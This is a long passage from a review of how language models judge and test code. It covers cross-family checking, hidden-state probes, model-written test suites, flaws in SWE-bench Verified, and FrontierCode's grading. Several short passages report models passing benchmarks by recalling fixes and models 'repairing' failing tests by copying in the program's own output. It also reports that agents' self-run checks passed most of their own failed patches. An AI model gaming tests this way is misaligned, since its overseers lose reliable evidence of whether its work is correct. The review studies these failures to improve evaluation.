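Gains were largest when a model from a different family checked the answers and smallest when a model checked its own. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than worse solvers did. Compared with worse solvers, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their own family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Across 108 cross-family pairs, the gain was also smaller for models whose answers were more alike in content and wording. In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues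 examined, reasoning training reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking across families.

Resemblance is probably only part of the explanation. Newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses a mistake in one check is likely to miss it in the next. The comparison itself is also skewed, because a strong model's partners from other families are, on average, weaker than it is, so they make more mistakes, and these are easier to detect.

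Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

For code, the evidence that models favour their own mistakes is mixed. Gu and colleagues found that models were no worse at judging their own counterfeits than those of other models. But when models in *Coding Triangle* (2025) judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their errors came from accepting wrong ones. The judges that Crupi and colleagues tested also consistently underrated functions written by people, which suggests that unfamiliar code is at a disadvantage.

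*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 texts, ten of them code, with 150 planted faults. Claude Opus 4.6 had probably written all the texts. GPT-5.4 and a fresh Claude session did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, but they found partly different ones. Both found 41% of the faults that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for two Claude sessions. One review from each model together found 57% of the faults, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. The advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant, so GPT-5.4's ability may matter as much as its being a different model. Because the faults were planted, the experiment does not show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

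Current models seem to have different weaknesses. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), models judged whether an AI agent's work met particular criteria. On coding tasks, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 21% on average. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. These tendencies may explain why some models judge the same material more strictly than others.

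### Signals inside the model

When a model judges a program, it may not use everything it has computed about that program. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states, and researchers can train a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them whether a program is correct. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared the hidden states for correct and incorrect programs written for the same task and found the main direction in which they differed. Using this direction to choose among a model's attempts raised its success rate on HumanEval by 21% relative to a single attempt, compared with 18% for the best existing method.

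Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested whether signals that a program is correct still work when the task or programming language changes. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged each one with a single word. Their balanced accuracy was between 57% and 74%. The researchers trained some probes to predict whether the program was correct and others to predict whether the model's verdict was correct, then compared the probes with the model's own confidence.

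The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The probes were trained on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and the library tasks come from BigCodeBench, which has more practical exercises.

| Model and question | Probe, contest problems | Probe, library tasks | Confidence, contest problems | Confidence, library tasks |
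|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: is the verdict right? | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss: is the verdict right? | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-Coder: is the program correct? | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss: is the program correct? | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

On contest problems, a probe of gpt-oss's hidden states predicted the model's wrong verdicts far better than its confidence did, so the hidden states contained information that the model had not used in its verdicts. The same probe did no better than chance on library tasks.

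Changing the programming language lowered scores less. For Qwen3-Coder, the verdict probe's score fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Campos and colleagues also built a probe that reads only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, which they found by copying pieces of the hidden state from one program to another and seeing when the answer changed. This probe's score fell only to 0.73, but the method gave no significant advantage on gpt-oss.

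Even the better scores are weak evidence about individual programs. One probe read Qwen3-Coder's hidden states before the model had written any code, and another read them while the model was judging code. Both scored 0.89 at predicting correctness. The first probe had information only about the task, so it must have learned which tasks the model tends to fail. When the researchers compared programs for the same task after a change of language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. These signals could help a developer decide which tasks need testing, but they are much less useful for choosing among several attempts at one task.

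### What longer reasoning changes

Many of the judges described here answered immediately or after little reasoning. A judge that reasons at length can trace a program step by step and try unusual inputs, and reasoning models did better in *CodeJudgeBench*. In a side test by Campos and colleagues, reasoning raised gpt-oss's balanced accuracy from 62% to 68%, using about 1,100 tokens (word fragments) per program. But reasoning doesn't always help. In the study of C programs, Qwen3-8B detected 49% of violations without reasoning and 48% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 detected 92% without extended reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports strong results on coding from finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria, so part of the weakness comes from how people use judges.

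Reasoning also improves the models that write the code. Zhou and colleagues found that two Qwen3 reasoning models used as judges caught more errors on easier problems, but still accepted more wrong answers as the models writing the code became stronger. Progress on a fixed set of programs can therefore overstate how well a judge will do on code from the next generation of models. Reasoning models have clearly narrowed the gap between writing and judging code on short programs. The gap still seems wide for changes to whole projects, where Cuadron and Gupta found that current models' verdicts were close to chance.

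If a judge ran the code, it wouldn't have to predict what the code does. But as *SolidCoder* points out, a test also needs an expected output, and nobody yet has the correct output for a new problem.

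## Are tests written by models a better check?

A model can check code by writing a test suite for a computer to run, so it doesn't have to predict what the code does. A strict verifier accepts only programs that pass every test, while others score programs by the share of tests they pass, called the pass rate. The model still has to reason about the task, because it writes each test's expected output by predicting what a correct program would return.

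Such a suite can fail in two ways. If an expected output is wrong, correct programs fail the test. If no input touches the case that a faulty program mishandles, the faulty program passes. Suppose a model writes three tests for the meeting-room task from the previous section, where the faulty function goes wrong when one booking lies inside another:

| Bookings | Expected output | Correct program | Faulty function |
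|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 11, 13 to 14 | 3 | returns 3, passes | returns 3, passes |
| 9 to 11, 10 to 12 | 4 | returns 3, fails | returns 3, fails |
| 9 to 12, 10 to 11 | 3 | returns 3, passes | returns 2, fails |

The expected output of 4 is a mistake, because it counts the hour from 10 to 11 twice. A strict verifier with this test rejects every correct program. Without the test in the last row, the suite would not distinguish the two programs. With all three tests, the correct program passes two and the faulty one passes one, so ranking by pass rate still puts the correct program first.

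Adding tests to a suite makes it more likely to catch a fault, but also more likely to contain a wrong expected output. If each expected output has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a suite of ten tests has a 60% chance of having every output right, and a suite of 25 has a 28% chance.

### Ranking programs by pass rate

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar et al., 2025) turned HumanEval and MBPP into sets of programs graded by quality. GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each problem, some deliberately flawed. The researchers ran each solution on extended versions of the benchmarks' own tests, which average 764 per problem for HumanEval and 109 for MBPP, and took the share it passed as its true quality. They then kept five programs per problem, with scores spread as evenly as possible from 100% to near zero.

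Each model wrote ten tests per problem without seeing the programs. Its top-1 accuracy is the share of problems for which its tests ranked the best program first. Random ranking would give 20%. The researchers also tried reward models, which are trained to give an answer a numerical score directly.

| Verifier | Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | own tests, with reasoning | 88% | 80% |
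| DeepSeek-R1 | own tests, with reasoning | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | own tests | 79% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | own tests | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | own tests | 56% | 49% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | reward model | 77% | 75% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | reward model | 76% | 75% |

Reasoning models did best, as they did in *CodeJudgeBench*. On MBPP, the two reward models in the table beat every non-reasoning model that wrote tests, but they identified the worst of the five programs only 39% and 46% of the time, compared with 80% for o3-mini. Increasing the number of tests from five to 25 raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on HumanEval from 78% to 92%, but its accuracy on MBPP levelled off at about 80%.

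These figures probably overstate how well all the verifiers perform. The selection procedure favors a runner-up that fails about a fifth of the reference tests, and the prompt for flawed programs suggested faults such as ignoring the last element of a list. A program written as a real attempt may fail on only one input in a thousand, which is harder to catch.

### Wrong expected outputs

A test suite with some bad tests can still be useful for ranking programs, but if a program must pass every test to be accepted, one wrong test can reject a correct program. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write one test suite for each HumanEval problem from its description alone, without reasoning first. They ran the suites on 2,464 programs, of which 1,560 were correct according to the extended tests. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19% to 42% of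 the correct programs and 2% to 6% of the wrong ones.

The largest of these models, with 72 billion parameters, had a TPR of 42% and an FPR of about 3%, so its J was 0.39. Passing its test suites is strong evidence that a program is correct, because it multiplies the odds by about 12, but failing them is only weak evidence that the program is wrong, because it multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.6.

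In a separate audit of 164 test suites written by the 14-billion-parameter model, 70% ran but rejected even the benchmark's reference solution, and another 9% crashed. Chen and colleagues then replaced each wrong expected output with whatever the reference solution returned. The share of usable suites rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still rejected 95% of wrong programs. The model had evidently chosen good inputs but worked out many of the expected outputs incorrectly. The suites that stayed broken required the function to raise an error on inputs the description never mentions.

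Reading the code looks better than testing it in this experiment. When the same Qwen models judged the same programs directly, their F1 scores were 0.74 to 0.90, against 0.31 to 0.59 for their test suites. But F1, which combines precision with the share of correct programs accepted, can be high even for a judge that is too lenient. Because 63% of these programs were correct, accepting all of them would score 0.78, higher than two of the four models. The 72-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher, at 0.90.

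The Qwen models are old by now, and the evidence is mixed on whether reasoning fixes such arithmetic errors. Reasoning narrowed the F1 gap between judging and test writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus, but brought no improvement for GPT-5.1. Tests written by small models can make results worse. In *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote tests for MBPP less accurately than it wrote programs. Ranking its programs by those tests gave worse results than not ranking them, even after voting and step-by-step reasoning had improved the tests.

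*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, makes a broader comparison of test writing and direct prediction of correctness. Both struggled on harder problems, but combining them consistently beat using either alone. One plausible reason is that they make different errors. A judge that reads the code tends to miss faults, while a test suite with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs as well as faulty ones.

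### Missing inputs

When a trusted program computes a test's expected outputs, they are wrong only where that program is wrong, and the main remaining risk is that the tests lack an input that would expose a bug. In LiveCodeBench, a model helps generate the inputs and a reference solution supplies the outputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a programming-practice site with its own hidden tests. There, 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones failed. *CodeJudgeBench* took its labels from LiveCodeBench, so some of the programs it labeled correct may be wrong.

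Test suites built mostly from model-generated material did even worse on programs written by people. Ma and colleagues found that people's mistakes are far more varied than models', which cluster in a few patterns, so tests aimed at typical model errors miss many human ones. This matters less when checking only model-written code, but the LeetCode comparison used such code, and many wrong programs still passed. When tests like these supply the reward in training, each error they miss can lead to a wrong program being rewarded.

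To measure test writing directly, the researchers built TCGBench. It contains 1,840 contest problems from three sites, AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder, with an average of 37 incorrect human submissions each. They used two measures:

- The *detection rate* is the share of wrong programs that a suite rejects, which is 1 minus the FPR.
- *Verifier accuracy* is the share of problems for which the suite rejects every known wrong program.

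Suppose two problems have ten wrong programs each, and the suites reject all ten for one problem and eight for the other. The detection rate is 90%, but verifier accuracy is only 50%.

When models wrote complete tests, with both inputs and outputs, few of the tests passed a check against a reference solution. The detection rate was often below 60%, and verifier accuracy was below 10%. Model-written programs also passed these tests much more easily than AtCoder's official tests.

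Random inputs with reference outputs worked better, but the gains from adding more soon shrank. Ma and colleagues describe this with an approximate formula. If a single test exposes a wrong program with average probability p, and the successes of different tests have correlation ρ, then

$$\text{detection rate} \approx 1-(1-p)^{\,n/(1+(n-1)\rho)}$$

for n tests. With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, ten tests catch 69% of wrong programs and a hundred catch 87%. No number of tests catches more than 89%, which ten fully independent tests would achieve. The correlation arises largely because some faults show up on almost any input and others only on rare ones, so further random inputs mostly catch the same programs again. (The ceiling is a feature of the approximation. Unlimited random testing would eventually reach any fault that it had some chance of reaching, but that could take a very long time.)

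SAGA, the method Ma and colleagues propose, deliberately targets the rare inputs. A model examines ten correct human solutions to a problem to find the special cases they handle. It also compares users' wrong submissions with their corrected versions to find what the users first missed. The model then writes scripts that generate such inputs and check that they obey the problem's rules. A reference solution computes the expected outputs.

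On 270 recent problems with an average of 41 wrong submissions each, SAGA reached a detection rate of 90.62% with 50 tests, so about four wrong programs got past its tests on an average problem. Its verifier accuracy, the share of problems on which the tests caught every wrong program, was 32.58%. Random inputs reached 81.07% and 16.72% on the two measures. If each wrong program had the same independent 91% chance of being caught, SAGA would catch all 41 on only about 2% of problems, so its misses must be concentrated on particular problems. Verifier accuracy also depends on how many wrong programs the researchers collected, because each extra one is another that the tests could miss.

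Neither measure counts correct programs that a suite rejects, so a suite that rejected every program would score 100% on both. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting the share of faulty programs caught together with the share of correct programs rejected. SAGA largely avoids wrongful rejections because it uses a reference solution. But someone checking code for a new problem usually has neither a reference solution nor a collection of human attempts.

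Newer systems need less help to find good test inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent received a problem description and one human solution, and could create up to 50 inputs per problem. On 26,682 faulty submissions to 106 AtCoder problems, the agents' suites caught 92% to 93%, compared with 94% for the official tests and 83% for the same number of random inputs. The Codex suites also exposed 589 wrong programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted.

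Part of this success comes from letting the agent run code while it writes the tests. On 19 recent Codeforces problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 90% of the wrong programs when it worked as an agent and 67% when it wrote its tests in a single response. Models may also write better tests when they can see the ones they have already written. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that tests written one after another are more accurate and more varied than tests written independently.

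Current agents thus choose test inputs almost as well as professional problem-setters, at least on contest problems. But to decide whether a program was wrong on AtCoder, Xie and colleagues used the outputs that eight accepted human solutions agreed on, not the agents' own predictions.

### Tests written after the code

Developers often ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied whether this order matters. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote ten solutions to each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For each task, the researchers selected the faulty solution that failed the fewest reference tests, but discarded it if it failed more than half of them.

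The same model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that contained its faulty program or in a fresh one with only the task description. A fault counted as detected if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. The difference was between 8 and 18 percentage points for every model, whether or not it used reasoning.

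Showing a model the code in a fresh conversation did similar harm. When the models could see the code, adding the task description improved detection by only about two points, so they apparently inferred what the program should do from the code itself. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or question their own tests did not close the gap. On MBPP, models wrote better tests even from deliberately vague descriptions than from the description and code together. Ficek and colleagues found the same effect a year earlier, even though they warned the models that the solution might be wrong.

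The number of tests does not explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests when it questioned its own work, but detected fewer faults than with the description alone. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, does not explain it either, because it was above 94% in nearly every condition. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also finds only weak correlations between coverage and bug detection when models write tests from buggy code.

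Tests written from the description alone detected more faults than tests written with the code in view, even though they were often less likely to include inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. Models that saw the code evidently still chose inputs that trigger the fault. In the meeting-room example, a model that has just written the faulty function may well try bookings from 9 to 12 and from 10 to 11, follow its own code, and record 2 as the expected output, so the test passes despite running the faulty case.

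Konstantinou and colleagues suspect the expected outputs for this reason, though they did not check them directly. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) supports their suspicion. Models that saw buggy code wrote many more tests that confirmed the faulty behaviour than models that saw the fixed version. Only 3% of the tests written by models that saw buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

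Starting a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, but a 25% detection rate is still low. The researchers chose faults that are hard to find, so the rate would be higher on a model's ordinary mistakes.

### When running code adds independent evidence

Running a program shows what it does on a given input, but whether that is evidence of correctness depends on where the expected output came from. At one extreme, the expected output comes from the program being checked, as when a model "repairs" a failing test by copying in whatever the program returned. Liang and colleagues point out that this can hide the violation the test should reveal. Such tests can detect later changes in the program's behaviour, but they cannot find existing faults.

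If a model works out a test's expected output from the task description alone, mistakes in the code don't affect it, but a misreading of the description can make both the code and the test wrong. For example, if a model takes "hours in use" to mean the total length of all bookings, its program returns 4 for bookings from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12, and its tests expect 4. The program passes, although the correct answer is 3 because the bookings overlap. Having the same model write the tests in a new conversation is unlikely to help if the wording is easy to misread that way.

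Using several models or several programs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Xie and colleagues compared the expected outputs for 1,795 test inputs with the answers of model-written programs that had passed the public examples. In 15 cases (under 1%), more of these programs gave the same wrong answer than gave the right one, which came from human solutions. Agreement is therefore usually a good sign, but in those cases a majority vote would have marked the correct programs wrong.

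Better evidence comes from a source that is unlikely to go wrong in the same way, such as an example the user has confirmed, an older program that people already trust, or a slow but simple solution that puts every booked hour into a set. Xie and colleagues used simple solutions like this to settle disputed outputs. A model can also write tests that don't require knowing the exact output. For instance, a test can check that adding a booking never reduces the number of hours in use. The faulty function fails this test because it returns 3 for a booking from 9 to 12, but 2 after a booking from 10 to 11 is added. The test would not catch a program that counts overlapping hours twice, because adding a booking never reduces that program's total either.

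## Can models check changes to real software projects?

Most professional programming involves changing existing software. The files that make up a project are called its *repository*, and a developer changes them with a *patch*, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The patch may be only a few lines long, but whoever checks it has to work out how the whole project will behave afterwards.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) describes a case in which a model wrongly judged two patches to Django, a Python framework for building websites, to be equivalent. Both patches tried to correct how Django prints the last two digits of a year before 1000, so that the year 476 gives 76. One of them used `format` to pad the year to four digits, then kept the last two. Python's built-in `format` would work here, but the Django file defines its own `format` outside the patch. That function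 expects a full date, so the patch crashes.

Requests are also usually vaguer than contest problems, which specify their inputs and outputs. A bug report may describe a single symptom. If the same bug also affects neighbouring code, a careful developer fixes both places, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) counts this as part of the job even when the request mentions only one. A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into it, may also reject a working patch because it touches unrelated files or will be hard to alter later.

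Researchers can't measure a verifier's accuracy without knowing which patches are correct, and that has proved hard to establish on real projects.

### SWE-bench Verified and its tests

Researchers usually study this question with SWE-bench, a set of problems released in 2023 and drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a bug report or feature request with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes two sets of tests that are hidden from the model. The first set fails on the old code and passes after a correct fix, and the second checks that everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. This selection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard test of coding agents.

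OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 82 of these problems (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

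One of the faulty problems comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem fails if it gives the function a different name. In a problem from the algebra library SymPy, the tests check all three bugs fixed by the original pull request, but the description covers only one.

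OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the other 362. Even if all 362 were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models had passed faulty tests anyway, evidently by relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one of them, it recalled, from Django's release notes, a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not. For some problems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or the problem's exact wording. A rising score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the benchmark in training.

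OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description specifies a single space, while its hidden test requires two. Other tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

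In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. They objected to the style of some, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

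That estimate already allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the agents, unlike human contributors, could not respond to criticism. Maintainers' verdicts are therefore an imperfect reference too.

METR also had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one. METR's patches came partly from weaker agents, whose failures are more likely to be real, which could explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit. As models improve, they solve the problems with sound tests, so problems with faulty tests make up a growing share of those left unsolved.

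Researchers at Northwestern University found that patches known to be wrong can also pass a project's existing tests, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026).

### Grading what maintainers would merge

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to measure whether maintainers would merge a model's patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, along with the criteria for grading them. Some criteria are *blockers*, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the grading methods, which version 2.0 largely keeps:

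| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests on the patched project |
| Behaviour, where many solutions are valid | A model adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together, then the tests run |
| Build, style and existing features | Runs commands such as the project's own checks |
| Tests written by the agent | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
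| Scope | Limits the files and number of lines changed, sometimes with a model's judgement |
| Code quality | A model compares the patch with a written criterion |

Language models therefore do part of the grading, and their errors can affect the score. A model that adapts a test to fit a patch could change the test so that it no longer catches a real fault. The check on the agent's own tests can also miss a wrong expected output, because a test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code whatever output it expects.

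In one task, the model has to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker because if somebody later sent warnings elsewhere, only the first line would follow. This blocker is arguably a hidden requirement about how to write the code, the same fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. In its defence, a good contributor could foresee the maintainer's reason for it, whereas the name `get_annotation` is close to arbitrary. Reasonable people will disagree about which requirements a contributor should be expected to foresee.

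Each author tests the grading by submitting a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution to see whether it passes, then a valid but unusual one to see whether it fails. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores spread out properly. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and the researchers attempt a random subset of the tasks themselves.

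For version 2.0, Cognition added more auditing by people and models, which often revealed cases that the projects' merged code had overlooked. The reference solution now differs from the original pull request in 80% of the tasks, compared with 60% in the first version. An agent also found a security vulnerability in one project's own solution, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after human review. The tasks are larger and have more blockers. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, compared with 53.3%.

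The evidence that the grading is accurate comes from the vendor. Lu, Pan and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks for the first version, but they describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. At launch, they planned not to publish the tasks, to keep models from training on them. This also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the audit. The research group Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info". METR's experience with merged patches also suggests that one maintainer's blockers may exclude work that another would accept.

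### Judging a patch without running it

Running a project's tests requires a working installation with the right versions of its dependencies. Setting this up for thousands of repositories is expensive, so researchers have tried several kinds of verifier that read code without running it. They mostly score these verifiers against SWE-bench's test results, but some of the tests are faulty. A verifier that accepts a correct patch is marked wrong if a faulty test rejected that patch.

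Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, compared four designs for a judge that predicts whether a patch would give the same test results as the human fix. They used 200 patches for SWE-bench Verified problems, written by an agent using Gemini 3 Pro. Half of the patches had passed the tests.

| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the request and the patches | 80% | 86% |
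| One call, with the full text of the changed files | 82% | 87.5% |
| Agent that explores the repository | 84.5% | 87% |
| Exploring agent with a structured template | 91.5% | 93% |

Measuring how similar the two patches were as text gave 73% accuracy, with the cut-off chosen to suit the data. Exploring the repository did not by itself help Opus, which got 87% right, one patch fewer than when it had only the changed files. With the template, it got 12 more patches right but took about twice as many steps. The template requires the agent to write down what each patch changes, trace every test through the code and predict whether it passes. If the patches differ, the agent has to name a test that shows the difference. The result resembles a proof, but no proof checker confirms the steps.

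On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78% to 89%. It mainly reduced false alarms, raising accuracy from 78% to 93% on pairs with the same test results. On pairs with different results, accuracy rose only from 79% to 83%. The agent's remaining errors on these pairs usually occurred because it did not follow every relevant path or missed part of a test.

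The judge reached 93% with access to the reference patch, and the exploring agents could read the tests that determined the right answer. Somebody reviewing new code has neither the patch nor the tests, so the 93% doesn't measure how well a model can review a new change. The method is better suited to training on old pull requests, where both exist and the aim is to avoid installing each project. Even there, precision depends on how often the model being trained writes correct patches. If both error rates were 7% and one patch in ten were correct, only 60% of the patches the judge accepted would be correct.

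A *rubric* is a list of criteria written for one task, and it does not need a reference patch. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each repository and write criteria about the size of the change, the request, the project's integrity, and behaviour at run time. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then read each patch and marked every criterion as met or not, without running anything. A patch that meets two criteria of weight 3 and misses one of weight 1 scores 6/7, or 0.86.

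Two smaller models each made 16 attempts at every SWE-bench Verified problem, and each verifier picked the attempt it scored highest. The table shows the share of problems solved:

| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Running tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| Score from GPT-5 after reading the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
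| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The benchmark's own tests (upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics beat the model-written tests by 5 to 7 points, and GPT-5 reading the patch by itself beat them by a smaller margin. Part of the reason is that a test has to run in the project before it can tell patches apart, and a failure to produce a test file counted as zero. The benchmark's own tests would have picked a successful attempt on about 11% more of the problems than the rubrics did, so the rubrics do not beat test execution in general. That gap may be slightly too wide because some of the benchmark's tests are faulty.

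*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter verifier for this task. The name refers to Docker, the software that usually packages each project's installation. The verifier receives the request, the reference patch and the candidate. It writes two to four questions, such as whether the change could break other code. Copies of the model search the repository for answers, and the model then gives a verdict. Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples from a larger model, keeping only those whose verdict matched the test results.

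Dockerless had an AUROC of 0.81 on patches for SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 without special training and 0.67 for the best earlier open verifier. Its AUROC fell to 0.72 on a second benchmark with several programming languages. Without any questions, it still reached 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, so exploring the repository accounts for only a small part of its advantage.

Zeng and colleagues also used the verdicts as rewards, training another 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The figures are the share of problems it solved on three benchmarks:

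| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Earlier open verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Running the tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with Dockerless as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with test execution on every benchmark. But training with test execution improved the model by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so the gap would probably have been small even if the Dockerless reward were much less accurate. On SWE-bench Pro, training with Dockerless brought no improvement. Overall, the results are encouraging for projects that are hard to install, provided that a reference patch exists.

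### When the agent can run the code

An agent with a working installation can try out a patch before submitting it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, measured how much this helps on 200 SWE-bench problems. In one condition, the agents could run anything. In another, the researchers told them not to run the project's tests and left out the software needed to do so. The success rates of the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, differed by an average of 1.25 percentage points between the two conditions, which is not statistically significant.

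The agents' own checks rarely caught their mistakes. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the tests the agents chose to run. As a verifier, such a check has a false positive rate of at least 0.81, although some of the "failed" repairs were probably correct and failed only because the tests used to judge them were faulty. An agent that has misunderstood a bug is likely to test for the wrong behaviour, just as models in smaller experiments wrote tests that their own faulty code passed.

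Memory could also explain why running code made so little difference, since an agent that remembers the fix does not need to test it. Lin and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model whose training data predates SWE-bench Verified. It solved 10% of the problems in both conditions. This is weak evidence against memory, because the underlying problems were public from 2023, a year before OpenAI selected the Verified subset. With so few successes, a modest benefit from running code would also be hard to detect. The older model's checks did catch most of its mistakes, as only 11% of its failed repairs passed them.

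### Code review in use

Automated reviewers check most pull requests at the software firm that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. Such a reviewer is more useful the more real faults it finds and the fewer wrong comments it makes, because developers have to read the wrong comments too.

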